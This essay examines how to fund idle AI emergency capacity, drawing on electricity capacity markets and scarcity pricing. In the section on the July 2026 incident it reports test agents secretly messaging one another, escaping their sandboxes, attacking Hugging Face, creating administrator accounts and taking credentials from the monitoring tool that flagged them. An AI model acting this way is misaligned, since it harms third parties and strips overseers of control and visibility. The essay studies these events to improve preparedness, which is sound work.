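# Paying for AI safety capacity that sits idle until a rare emergency

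## The three kinds of standby capacity and the comparison with electricity

In AI safety, standby capacity means the people, machines or systems that an organisation keeps ready for an emergency and uses little otherwise. The main kinds are response teams, computing power reserved for evaluating models, and infrastructure for shutting a model down. An AI emergency is an event in which an AI system threatens severe harm and someone must respond within minutes to weeks, such as a model escaping the computers meant to contain it or an attacker stealing a powerful model. Using standby capacity in an emergency is called activation.

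All three kinds of standby capacity are hard to fund because they cost money every year, even if no emergency occurs. A finance director looking for savings will eventually notice a trained team with nothing to do. The electricity industry has long had the same problem with power plants that run only a few hours a year. It has two established ways of paying for them, and real shortages have tested both.

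*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommended that the US government set up an AI emergency response unit, staff a hotline with people trained to recognise AI threats, write response plans and hold regular drills. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI system should trigger an emergency response. A real case occurred in July 2026.

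### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, a model tries to break into a piece of software through one particular weakness. OpenAI ran it on tens of thousands of agents (copies of a model that act on a computer by themselves), each in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Many of the tasks had no solution. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, counted roughly 1,200 agents that found a way to leave one another messages, although OpenAI had intended them to work alone (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR concluded that they did so mainly to find out how the test's scoring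 worked.

The agents reached the open internet on July 8 and, according to OpenAI's technical report, broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face noticed first and announced on July 16, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that its AI-assisted monitoring had flagged an intrusion and that its staff had closed the way in. Neither company yet knew whose model was responsible, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, OpenAI was alerted to unusual activity inside its research network, and on July 20 the two companies found that they had been tracing the same stolen credentials. OpenAI (2026) made its part public on July 21.

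There had been earlier warnings. In late May a team inside OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 an alert led responders to a run of ExploitGym, and the staff on call advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On July 5, after agents had overloaded a shared service, responders found signs of a serious break-in, took the service offline and rebuilt it. Testing resumed on July 7. The leaders handling the July 5 episode did not realize that the agents' messages were significant.

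So OpenAI had people on call and alarms reached them, but the weak point was the decision to stop. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI conceded that it should have responded sooner to some early signals, and promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can halt a run.

The damage was small compared with what emergency planners prepare for. OpenAI reported no effect on customer data, and Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. But responders needed all three kinds of standby capacity within about three weeks, and they had to improvise part of each.

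### What each kind does and what it costs

A response team works out what an AI system is doing, cuts off its access, repairs the damage and warns others at risk. Before an emergency, it needs to have trained people on call, permission to enter the affected systems, and agreements with outside specialists. OpenAI had much of this in place. In the first hours of July 20, its responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. The security firm CrowdStrike helped check the findings.

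The independent inquiry was more improvised. METR agreed terms with OpenAI on July 29, nine days after the link to Hugging Face became known. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. They spent six, over three visits, as gaps in the early data became clear.

Evaluation compute is computing power set aside for examining AI models, either by testing one that may be dangerous or by reading through the records of what it did. Besides chips, it requires software and models that staff have already vetted and have permission to use on dangerous material. Hugging Face learned this during its own emergency, when it had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. It first turned to commercial AI models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work. Fortune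 (2026) reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download), on its own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. It advised other defenders to have such a model "vetted and ready before an incident".

METR ran into similar safeguards until OpenAI lifted them for the inquiry. It then needed a high usage limit, because it had about 1,300 records of agents' activity, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). OpenAI raised the limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million, and then to 400 million. METR estimated that it used about $400,000 of free credit, and judged that a similar inquiry without AI help would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available.

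That sum is the price of six days' use, so it is a poor guide to the cost of keeping the same amount of computing power free all year. METR had the computing power only because the company under investigation chose to provide it. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did most of the reading, was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but could not rule them out.

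Shutdown infrastructure lets people stop a model. It includes controls that end the jobs in which the model runs, cut its network connections and lock away its weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model. Someone has to build those controls in advance, keep a list of where every copy runs, and decide who may order a shutdown. OpenAI began stopping the active tests soon after the July 19 alert and blocked ExploitGym completely on July 20. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models mainly responsible. On July 29, nine days after OpenAI learned what its agents had done, staff found one more saved version still in use and shut that down too. OpenAI has since paused some training and begun building tools to halt test runs across the company.

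A government would find it harder still. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concluded that US officials could not quickly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. Even if they could, the data centre might keep running on its on-site backup power, as data centres did in two recent events when the grid connection failed.

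The cost of each kind of standby capacity has three parts. The division below is inferred from how the capacity works, because the accounts of July contain few prices.

| | Building | Keeping ready | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response team | Recruiting and training; agreeing access and authority | Salaries or standing fees; drills | Overtime, outside experts, staff taken off other work |
| Evaluation compute | Buying or contracting for chips; vetting models and test software | The value of the other work the chips could do; upkeep and replacement | Power and running costs; delay to any work that has to make way |
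| Shutdown infrastructure | Halt controls; a list of running copies; legal authority | Testing, and updates as the company's systems change | Research and services lost while the model is stopped |

Response teams and evaluation compute probably cost most to keep ready, while shutdown infrastructure probably costs most to use. The main cost of a response team is paying people in quiet years. Idle chips cost their owner the income they could have earned, which may be large when computing power is scarce, though the owner can recover some of it by letting others use them in the meantime. A halt control is probably cheap to maintain but expensive to use. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" from pausing and securing the company's work after the incident, but gives no figure. A yearly fee for readiness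 could therefore solve most of the funding problem for a response team and still leave an executive reluctant to order a shutdown.

### Idle capacity and everyday safety work

Much of what companies spend on safety pays for systems in regular use rather than standby capacity. After the incident, OpenAI extended its automated monitoring, in which AI systems check the reasoning and actions of other AI systems for signs of misconduct. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. That is a large expense, but the monitors run continuously and catch cheating and minor rule-breaking in ordinary training, so a manager can see what the money buys.

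Standby capacity is used once a monitor raises its most serious kind of alert. OpenAI then pages its safety, security and research teams, and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Their readiness to respond at any hour is standby capacity, and so is the control they would use to pause the activity. Many cases are mixed, such as an engineer who repairs routine faults by day and carries the emergency pager at night. As a rough test, standby capacity is whatever an organisation could cancel if it knew that no emergency would come that year. In this example, it could cancel the night rota but would still need the engineer for routine repairs.

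The distinction matters for funding because everyday work can be justified in an ordinary budget, while idle capacity cannot. But idle capacity is not necessarily the better purchase, since a response team is of little use if nobody alerts it. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, though it made this estimate with hindsight, after tuning the monitors to recognise the sort of behaviour it was looking for. Before July, it ran no such monitoring on these tests.

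### Why electricity is the comparison

Supply and demand on a power grid must balance at every moment. *Resource Inadequacy*, a primer on power shortages from Resources for the Future, explains that even small deviations can cause outages. Electricity is expensive to store, and a new gas or coal plant takes about four years to build, not counting permits and the wait for a grid connection. Extra capacity therefore has to be in place before a shortage begins, including plants that run only in the few hottest or coldest hours of the year. AI responders are in a similar position, since no one can recruit and train a team, or trace every running copy of a model, in the hours after an alarm.

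One way to pay for such plants is scarcity pricing, which lets the price of electricity rise so high in a shortage that a few hours' income pays for capacity that sits idle the rest of the year. Texas mostly relies on this design, known as an energy-only market because generators earn money by selling energy and receive no separate fee for being available. In February 2021 the price there reached $9,000 per megawatt-hour, so a 100-megawatt plant running for an hour at that price took in $900,000. The drawback is that this income is uncertain, so a developer who would profit only in an unusually cold year may decide not to build, even though customers would badly want the plant when the cold came.

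The other way is to pay for availability directly. A capacity market does this through an auction that pays suppliers in advance, whether or not anyone calls on them. A regulator or an approved independent body first works out how much capacity the system needs. Most of the United States uses some version of a "1 in 10" standard, under which shortages should cause outages only once in ten years. Plant owners then offer capacity at a price, the auction selects the cheapest combination that meets the need, and electricity buyers share the bill. The owners gain a steadier income, and the buyers take on the risk of paying for plants they turn out not to need.

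Under either design, planners need to estimate the harm from a shortage so they can judge when another spare plant would cost more than it is worth. The value of lost load is the estimated loss to customers from each unit of electricity they wanted and did not get. If a blackout leaves a town short of 100 megawatt-hours and costs its people $1 million, the value of lost load is $10,000 per megawatt-hour. Real estimates vary widely with the method, and the loss depends on where and when the power fails and for how long.

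### Where the comparison is weak

There is no known auction or shortage price for AI standby capacity, so we can only infer how either design would work for AI, and the differences between electricity and AI limit that inference.

Megawatt-hours are interchangeable, and a meter records whether a plant delivered them. Emergency response has no comparable unit. OpenAI's responders removed 22 accounts, but that count does not show whether the response was fast or thorough enough, and METR's terms excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's own investigation. There is also no accepted figure for the harm an uncontained model does in an extra hour, which would be the equivalent of the value of lost load in electricity. A contract that pays for AI readiness will have to rely on a cruder measure, such as response times in a drill.

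Grid operators also get frequent practice. Blackouts from lack of supply are rare by design, but spare capacity runs low and prices climb often enough for operators to learn which plants start when called. AI has had no comparable run of small emergencies, though it has had small incidents. The Decoder reported that METR has documented dozens across the major AI companies and wants the companies to log them systematically and investigate the most serious. Such a record would provide some of the missing evidence, but a minor case of cheating on a test may reveal little about how a team would cope with a model spreading through other people's computers.

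A grid also has an operator, a central body that watches the whole system, declares a shortage and tells plants to run. In July 2026 four days passed between Hugging Face's announcement of the intrusion and the discovery that OpenAI's agents were probably behind it, and no central body oversaw both companies and could make the connection sooner. Governments have begun to look for a remedy. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, from Bureau of AI, described three proposals from California and Congress in November 2026 that bear on emergency shutdowns. None is yet law, and all depend on someone recognising an imminent catastrophe. Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. The comparison with a grid works better inside a single company, which can see its own models and order its staff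 to stop them.

A last difference is that an AI system can interfere with the response. Cold weather can disable a power plant just when people need it, but it doesn't target the plant. On July 19, agents inside OpenAI's research network obtained credentials belonging to the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm that day.

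## How much standby capacity is worth holding, and why firms hold less

The standard method for deciding how much standby capacity to hold multiplies the loss that the capacity would prevent by the chance of needing it. Another unit of capacity, such as a second response team, is worth holding while

yearly chance of needing it × loss it would prevent > yearly cost

The yearly cost is the cost of keeping the unit ready plus a year's share of what it cost to build. Activation costs arise only in an emergency, so the planner subtracts them from the loss prevented. The planner also allows for failure, so a team that would stop a $1 billion loss half the time prevents $500 million on average. The planner counts only the loss this unit would prevent beyond what existing units already would. A first team might prevent most of the damage and a fifth hardly any, so at some point adding another is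 no longer worth the cost.

### The electricity version

Electricity planners use the same rule, but they count hours of shortage instead of the chance of one large event. Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft (2013), in *Capacity Market Fundamentals*, work through a case in which a megawatt of reliable capacity costs $80,000 a year and the value of lost load is $20,000 per megawatt-hour. Suppose blackouts last five hours in an average year. One more megawatt would run for those five hours and save customers $100,000, so it is worth building. As more plants open, the blackouts get shorter. At four hours a year the next megawatt saves exactly the $80,000 that it costs, and building should stop there. In general,

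hours of blackout worth tolerating = yearly cost of a megawatt ÷ value of lost load

The formula leaves out fuel costs, because a plant that runs four hours a year burns very little. It also implies that a well-planned grid will have some blackouts, since preventing the last few minutes of outage would cost more than customers lose from them.

The answer is only as reliable as the estimate of the value of lost load. Cramton and Stoft (2006), in *The Convergence of Market Designs for Adequate Generating Capacity*, put the usual estimates between $2,000 and $250,000 per megawatt-hour. For the same $80,000 plant, the low figure would justify 40 hours of blackout a year and the high one about 19 minutes. A "1 in 10" standard avoids the need for this estimate, but Cramton and colleagues point out that planners disagree about what it allows. Some read it as 24 hours of blackouts in ten years, and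 others as a single event of perhaps three hours. Still, they estimate that the choice changes the cost of electricity only slightly, by perhaps less than one percent, because spare plants are cheap compared with the whole electricity system.

### A worked example for AI

In an invented example, a response team costs $80 million a year and would prevent $10 billion of loss in an AI emergency. The team is worth keeping if the chance of an emergency is above 0.8 percent a year (one in 125), which is the team's yearly cost divided by the loss it would prevent.

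Suppose that an AI company pays for the team but would bear only 5 percent of the loss, and other people would bear the rest. The team would then save the company $500 million in an emergency. A company that looked only at its own accounts would pay $80 million a year for the team only if it thought the annual chance of an emergency was at least 16 percent, or about one every six years. The table adds a middle case, in which ten such companies act together, and shows what the team is worth to each group if the true chance is 2 percent a year.

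| Who is deciding | Loss the team saves them | Chance at which it pays | Yearly value at a 2 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone affected | $10 billion | 0.8 percent | $200 million |
| Ten companies bearing 5 percent each | $5 billion | 1.6 percent | $100 million |
| One company bearing 5 percent | $500 million | 16 percent | $10 million |

At a 2 percent chance of an emergency, a standby team that costs $80 million a year is worth $200 million a year to society but only $10 million a year to the company. The company would need another $70 million a year to break even.

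### Missing money

Electricity economists use the term "missing money" for the gap between what standby capacity costs and what its owner can expect to earn from it. Roy Shanker introduced the phrase in 2003 in comments to the US federal energy regulator.

Cramton and Stoft calculated how far power plants' earnings would fall short of their fixed costs in New England. With enough plants to meet the reliability standard, the region's grid operator expected at most 25 hours of shortage a year. The price in those hours could reach $1,000 per megawatt-hour, and a plant built for peak demand cost about $100 per megawatt-hour to run. Its owner could therefore earn at most 25 × $900, or $22,500, a year for each megawatt, against fixed costs of roughly $95,000. Across a market of 30,000 megawatts, the shortfall was more than $2 billion a year.

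Plants in such a market can still recover their costs, because if nobody builds, shortages get longer until plants are profitable again. Cramton and Stoft object that this happens at a level of reliability nobody wants. They estimated that in California, which had a lower price limit of $250, prices might have to stay at the limit for about 400 hours a year before investors would build.

Regulators capped prices because a generator can push the price up when supply is tight by holding back some of its output. Early US markets had no caps, and prices in the East and Midwest rose above $5,000 several years running, sometimes in suspicious circumstances. But the caps also removed much of the income that would have paid for spare plants.

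*Capacity Payments in Imperfect Electricity Markets* (Joskow 2007) models a grid on which lost load is worth $4,000 per megawatt-hour. If the regulator caps the price at $500, investors build fewer plants, and customers suffer nearly 200 hours of rolling blackouts a year, ten times the efficient number. Plant owners who receive about a tenth of what their capacity is worth don't build more until the need is about ten times greater. Likewise, the invented AI company, which bears a twentieth of the loss, doesn't add standby capacity until the chance of needing it is twenty times higher.

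### Why an AI company's share is small

The simplest reason AI emergency capacity is underfunded is that much of the harm from an emergency falls on outsiders. In July 2026, part of the harm fell on Hugging Face, and a worse emergency could harm people who had never dealt with any AI company. Price caps don't explain the shortfall, because AI emergency response has no price for a regulator to cap.

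Shareholders can lose no more than they have invested, so even if a court made the developer pay for everything, the company's losses would stop at roughly what it is worth. If a company worth $20 billion caused $200 billion of harm, its owners would bear at most 10 percent of it, and at most 1 percent if the harm were $2 trillion. The incentive to prepare is therefore weakest for the largest emergencies, where preparation would be worth most.

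Electricity suppliers face a version of this problem. *An attempt to remedy the consequences of a distortionary policy*, a 2026 essay on power markets, describes work by Ke Xin Zuo, Joshua Macey and Jacob Mays on the penalties that plant owners pay when they fail to deliver power. A penalty large enough to make owners careful can also bankrupt many of them when a storm disables their plants at the same time. Bankruptcy acts as a kind of insurance, because owners who expect to go bankrupt anyway have less to fear from a penalty.

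Free riding further reduces the incentive. In the table, ten companies together would gain $100 million a year from a team costing $80 million. If they split the bill equally, each pays $8 million for a $10 million benefit. But a company that lets the other nine pay gets the same benefit for free. Those nine would still come out slightly ahead. If only eight paid, each would only break even, and if another left, the arrangement would fail.

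Mengesha makes this argument about AI in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*. AI companies' published policies concentrate on preventing harm and include little about responding together once prevention fails. Mengesha attributes this to incentives, because the benefits of readiness spread widely while the burden falls on whoever has to slow development, restrict a product or "invest in standby capacity". The July incident is a small example, in which Hugging Face paid for the monitoring that caught the intrusion and OpenAI also benefited from having its agents discovered.

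Uncertainty can make cooperation even harder. Mengesha cites experiments by the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg in which players share the cost of avoiding a catastrophic threshold. When players did not know where the threshold was, contributions collapsed, even among people who wanted everyone to cooperate. AI companies face similar uncertainty because they disagree about which capabilities are dangerous and cannot see how their rivals would respond to an alarm. Mengesha proposes a public registry where companies and agencies would file their plans for set scenarios and the resources they would use. The registry would make free riding easier to see, but it would not by itself fund any company's team.

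Competition adds a cost beyond the yearly bill. A company's profits depend on being early to market, and engineers rehearsing an emergency are not working on the next model. A long pause could cost far more than the team if it let a rival overtake the company. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's February 2026 safety policy makes any slowdown depend on whether rivals have taken measures that others can verify.

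These explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them in AI is thin. Mengesha argues from incentives and comparisons with other fields, not from data on what companies spend. A company might also hold more capacity than its share of the loss would justify, because it could lose customers or face new regulation after an emergency, or because its staff care about the harm. The true figure could be much higher or lower than the 5 percent in the example.

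### Disbelief that a high price will be honoured

A private firm could try to profit from emergencies by keeping a response team idle for years and charging an enormous fee when a company or government needed it. No such AI business appears to exist, and experience in the electricity industry suggests why investors would hesitate to fund one.

Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the firm has a 2 percent chance each year of selling its services for $4 billion. Its expected income is $80 million a year, just enough to pay for the team. But a government facing a catastrophe might order the firm to help at a price the government sets, or refuse to pay afterwards. If investors think the firm has only an even chance of collecting the $4 billion, its expected income falls to $40 million. That no longer covers the team's cost, so the promise of a large payment can fail to fund the team before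 any emergency shows whether the government would pay.

Plant owners have good reason to worry that regulators will hold prices down during shortages. Joskow notes that doing so in only those few hours can ruin the investment. Texas lowered its price cap after the storm of February 2021. In *A survey of capacity mechanisms with lessons for the Swedish electricity market*, Holmberg and Tangeras (2023) consider it efficient to pay plants only for the energy they sell, but add that politicians and households often find long periods of high prices unsustainable.

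Paying for availability in advance doesn't remove the problem. PJM, which runs the grid and power markets in a large part of the eastern United States, has its own capacity market, which it described in May 2026 as stuck in a "credibility trap" (PJM, 2026). High prices ought to attract new plants, but they also provoke a political reaction. Investors expect governments to intervene, so they put less weight on those prices when deciding whether to build, which leaves supply short and prices high. Many now want long-term certainty about their revenue before they build.

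Economists disagree about how much risk alone deters investment. Joskow dismissed the idea that volatile prices keep investors away, since companies routinely build oil and gas facilities even though the prices of their products swing widely. He worried more about changes in the rules. After the Texas storm, Mays, Craig and colleagues gave risk a larger role. They assume that investors dislike risk and cannot trade all of it away. Under those assumptions, private owners can invest too little in preparing for rare events, even if the market would pay them well when one came. This account probably fits AI better than Joskow's, because an oil producer sells something every year, whereas an AI response firm might wait decades for its first large fee.

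### Would better pricing be enough?

Some economists think that paying for idle capacity doesn't fix the underlying problem. If generators earn too little to keep spare capacity because prices are too low, regulators could let prices rise to what electricity is worth in a shortage, and the separate payments would be unnecessary.

William Hogan's *On an "Energy Only" Electricity Market Design for Resource Adequacy* (2005) makes this case. A new plant for peak demand needed about $65,000 a year per megawatt, which it could earn in 65 hours at prices $1,000 per megawatt-hour above its running cost. If regulators pay for capacity instead, they have to decide how much to buy and what counts as capacity, and customers pay for their mistakes. Hogan also warned that "missing incentives" accompany missing money, because a flat yearly fee doesn't reward owners for having their plants running in the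 critical hour, as a high price does.

Michael Hogan (2016) makes a similar argument in a paper for the Regulatory Assistance Project, an advisory group on energy policy. He would first correct whatever holds prices down, and have regulators add the missing amount to energy prices until that is done. *An attempt to remedy the consequences of a distortionary policy* goes further, arguing that customers seem unable to respond to prices mainly because the rules keep them on flat rates, and that capacity payments then become permanent as businesses come to depend on them.

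The main reply is that in a blackout there is no market price to restore. Most customers neither see the hourly price nor react to it, and the grid operator can usually cut off whole districts but not individual homes. So when supply runs short, no price brings demand down to match it, and an official has to decide what generators are paid. Cramton and colleagues conclude that both designs depend equally on regulators, who must estimate the value of lost load under one and how much capacity to buy under the other. A price left to the market can also be too high. In their example, a few unusual buyers drive it to $20,000 when power is worth $10,000 to the average customer, and investors respond by building too much.

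Joskow favours better pricing but doubts that it would close the gap. He found that US prices over six years rarely reached the caps even when supply was short, so the caps could not be the whole cause. He gave more weight to what grid operators do in an emergency. For instance, they typically lower the voltage by 5 percent before ordering blackouts, which reduces demand and therefore the price when the price should be rising. If the whole network collapses, generators cannot sell anything, so nobody is paid for preventing a collapse. Drawing on work with Jean Tirole, Joskow therefore treats reserves against a collapse as partly a public good, which a market will not supply in the right amount.

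In practice both sides still have influence. Bruegel's *Europe’s electricity capacity mechanisms need to be better coordinated* (2025) found that capacity payments appear set to become permanent in much of Europe. PJM has included a larger role for energy prices among three options for reform, but has not recommended any of them.

For AI, the closest equivalent to better pricing would be making developers pay for all the harm they cause. This comparison is an inference, since the electricity economists do not discuss AI. In the invented example, full liability would lower the company's threshold from 16 percent to 0.8 percent, and it would reward the company for responding effectively as well as for having a team. But a court would have to put a value on the harm, much as a regulator has to estimate the value of lost load, and the company could still go bankrupt. In the worst emergencies,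 there might be no working court and no company left to pay damages, which resembles Joskow's point about a network collapse. Liability could therefore probably fund much of the preparation for moderate emergencies, where the developer survives to pay, but preparation for the largest would need another source of money.

### When nobody knows the probability

The sizing rule depends on the yearly chance of an emergency and the loss the team would prevent, and neither is known for AI. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research collected 12 published scenarios for losing control of an AI system and compared their severity by economic damage, on a scale from zero to $555 trillion. They decline to estimate how likely any scenario is. If the hypothetical $80 million team could prevent a $1.4 billion loss, it would be worth keeping at a yearly chance above 5.7 percent. If it could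 prevent a $555 trillion loss, a yearly chance of about one in seven million would be enough. This range is wide enough to support almost any view about how much to spend.

The rule still has some use because a planner can work out the threshold probability at which a team becomes worth its cost, then ask whether anyone can confidently place the risk below it. That can settle easy cases. A team worth its cost at a one-in-a-thousand chance of an emergency needs little debate if most experts put the risk far higher, while one worth its cost only at 30 percent is hard to defend. For thresholds in between, the planner needs a different method.

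Governments often begin by ranking risks by likelihood and damage, which works badly for events without a track record. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of influenza, which topped the UK's register of national risks from 2008 to 2020. The UK's plans did not account for the spread of COVID-19 by people without symptoms. The UK's assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, which could exclude many AI emergencies.

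They instead propose capability-based planning, which defence and disaster planners already use. The planner asks what a government would need to be able to do across many futures, without first deciding which future is likely. The pilot covered four kinds of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyber attacks using AI. For each kind, the team chose three yes-or-no features and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. For loss of control, one feature was whether AI systems had begun to improve themselves. The team wanted to cover varied cases, including ones that seemed unlikely.

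The team then listed 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as cutting off the deployment of a model. Raters judged every capability they assessed against each scenario, asking:

- whether the scenario creates a need for it
- whether a competent government could put it together in time without preparation
- whether the response would fail without it
- how effective it would be, on a three-point scale
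- how much harm using it would do, on a three-point scale

The resulting matrix contains no probabilities. A government turns it into priorities by picking a decision rule. It could favour capabilities that help in the most scenarios without backfiring, or only those that change the outcome of a crisis. A cautious government could exclude anything whose use might harm third parties. It could concentrate on capabilities with no substitute, or buy protection against only the worst scenarios.

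Most of these rules produced nearly the same ranking, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries at or near the top. If that held up in a larger study, a government could start preparing these two before its officials had agreed on how much risk to accept. The ranking was very different under the rule that counted only decisive capabilities. Mobilising institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios under that rule, while containing a deployed model qualified in 32 percent. This difference matters for funding because coordination is fairly cheap to prepare and useful in many emergencies, whereas containment may sit idle for years before an emergency in which it decides the outcome.

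The pilot also gives a rough idea of what has to exist before an emergency. For each kind of threat, the team measured the gap between what the scenarios called for and what a competent government could improvise. The gap was 62 percent for loss of control, 57 percent for concentration of power, 38 percent for biological attacks, and 36 percent for cyber attacks. Existing public health and cybersecurity agencies can do part of the work in a biological or cyber attack, but nothing comparable exists for an AI system that has escaped control.

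### Capabilities that work only together

Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of the 65 capabilities. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of those at once, with no realistic substitute for any of them. They conclude that a single missing capability "voids the response".

Emergency capabilities may be complements, meaning each is worth little without the others. For example, a team that can trace every copy of an escaped model prevents no harm if nobody has the authority to shut the copies down. If capabilities are complements, valuing capacity one unit at a time doesn't work. That method suits power plants, which are substitutes for one another. An extra megawatt helps whether or not anyone builds the next one, and each addition is worth a little less than the last.

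Suppose a response needs 12 capabilities, each costing $10 million a year, and only all 12 together would prevent a loss of $10 billion. If the chance of an emergency is 2 percent a year, the full set is worth $200 million a year, which exceeds its $120 million cost. But a government that starts with nothing and applies the sizing rule to one capability at a time will reject them all, because each is worthless without the other eleven. A government that already has eleven will value the twelfth at the full $200 million. If it valued every capability this way, it would count the same benefit twelve times, for a total of $2.4 billion.

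The remedy is to apply the rule to the whole set. Dividing $120 million by $10 billion gives a threshold of 1.2 percent, below which the government should buy none of the twelve items. Budgets seldom work this way, because separate departments usually pay for separate items. A department that cuts its own item saves $10 million but destroys $200 million of value. When different organisations hold the items, each may also wait for the others to commit before paying for its own.

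Complementarity also makes reliability more important. If each of the 12 capabilities works 95 percent of the time, and they fail independently, all of them work together only 54 percent of the time. The set is then worth $108 million a year, less than it costs. Raising each capability's reliability to 99 percent increases the value to about $177 million. On these numbers, drills and repairs that achieve this could be worth up to $69 million a year, although they would add no new capability.

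This argument depends on whether responses fail when one part is missing, and the pilot is weak evidence that they do. The researchers rated the capabilities themselves, no capability had more than two ratings, and they say they treat the specific ranking as tentative. The figure of 12 is also the highest for any scenario, not a typical one. Biological scenarios needed few capabilities, and one scenario about concentration of power had none that was indispensable.

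The method may overstate how much the capabilities depend on one another. Raters had to answer yes or no to whether a response would fail without a capability, so they could not record that it would only go worse. They could also answer yes if the response would fail without some other measure that relied on the capability. These rules make it easy to count many capabilities as essential, and the claim that one gap makes the whole response fail follows largely from the wording of the question. The 52 capabilities still unrated create a bias in the other direction, because some of them may also be essential.

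The July incident, which was much milder than the pilot's scenarios, suggests something less strict. OpenAI's responders overlooked one saved version of a model, but the rest of their work was still useful. The June alert, however, achieved little because nobody stopped the test. Real responses probably have a few parts that everything else depends on, including the decision to stop, and many others whose absence does only partial damage.

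The pilot is therefore more useful for finding such parts than for setting a budget. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their matrix does not show how to divide money between capabilities or when to invest. Their most practical advice, which would cost little to follow, is to decide in advance which institution leads in each kind of crisis and to check which contacts at AI companies and allied governments would take part. A government could test the stronger claim with drills that each remove one capability. If the response fails every time, the government should fund the set as a single item. If it only slows down, valuing the capabilities separately is a reasonable approximation.

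## Paying through very high prices in a shortage

Texas is the main example of scarcity pricing in the United States. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that meets about 90 percent of the state's electricity demand, and a regulator, the Public Utility Commission of Texas, caps the price. On an ordinary day ERCOT calls on the cheapest plants first, and every plant that runs is paid the running cost of the most expensive one needed. A plant needed only in emergencies earns almost nothing until spare capacity runs low and a formula raises the price.

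### The reserve formula

Texas adopted a formula because generators' own offers did not reliably raise the price when power was short. During a freeze on February 2, 2011, according to King, in *Evolution and Value of the ERCOT Operating Reserve Demand Curve*, the price touched its cap for part of the day but not throughout, although ERCOT was cutting customers off until after 1 p.m. William Hogan proposed tying the price to the chance of a blackout, and ERCOT began doing so in 2014. In the wording of ERCOT (2018), the probability that reserves fall below a set minimum multiplies the difference between the value of lost load and the current cost of energy:

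price adder = (value of lost load − current energy cost) × probability of shortage

If lost load is worth $9,000 per megawatt-hour, energy costs $50 and the probability is 0.1, the adder is ($9,000 − $50) × 0.1, or $895, and generators receive $945 in total. Subtracting the energy cost keeps the total from rising above the value of lost load, as the table shows for an energy cost of $50.

| Probability of shortage | Price if lost load is worth $9,000 | Price if lost load is worth $5,000 |
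|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 | $50 |
| 0.1 | $945 | $545 |
| 0.5 | $4,525 | $2,525 |
| 1 | $9,000 | $5,000 |

To estimate the probability that reserves will fall below the minimum, ERCOT (2022) compared its hour-ahead forecasts of reserves with actual reserves and fitted a bell curve to the errors. If the errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 1,000 megawatts, reserves that are 1,280 megawatts above the minimum have about a 10 percent chance of falling below it.

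Officials chose the formula's main numbers rather than measuring them. ERCOT set the minimum at 2,000 megawatts, above the level at which it would start cutting customers off, partly to encourage investment. Changes in 2019 and 2020 shifted the bell curve so that the same reserves produced a larger adder. Officials also set the $9,000 without asking customers what a blackout costs them. *Hayek and the Texas blackout* (Littlechild and Kiesling, 2021) cites an earlier account in which officials used that figure because the commission had already chosen it as the future price cap.

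A new plant for peak demand needed to earn about $105,000 a year per megawatt, which would take just under 12 hours at the price cap of $9,000 per megawatt-hour. But by one retailer's count, the Texas price was at the cap for only three hours between 2015 and early February 2021. Owners therefore depended on smaller additions to the price, and their income varied widely. A typical peak plant would have earned almost $150,000 per megawatt above its running costs in 2019 and about $50,000 in 2020.

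Owners can smooth this income by selling power in advance at a fixed price. They still have a reason to be ready, because an owner who has sold power and cannot produce it must buy a replacement at the shortage price. Buying ahead protects retailers from price spikes. Scarcity pricing therefore works best when most of the market has bought or sold ahead and few people pay the extreme price.

### The December 2025 redesign

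On December 5, 2025, Texas replaced the single reserve formula. Until then, ERCOT bought reserves mainly a day ahead and used the adder to include their value in the energy price. It now makes one real-time decision about which plants and batteries will produce energy and which will stand in reserve. If it needs energy from a battery held in reserve, it can move the reserve duty to another supplier (ERCOT, 2025).

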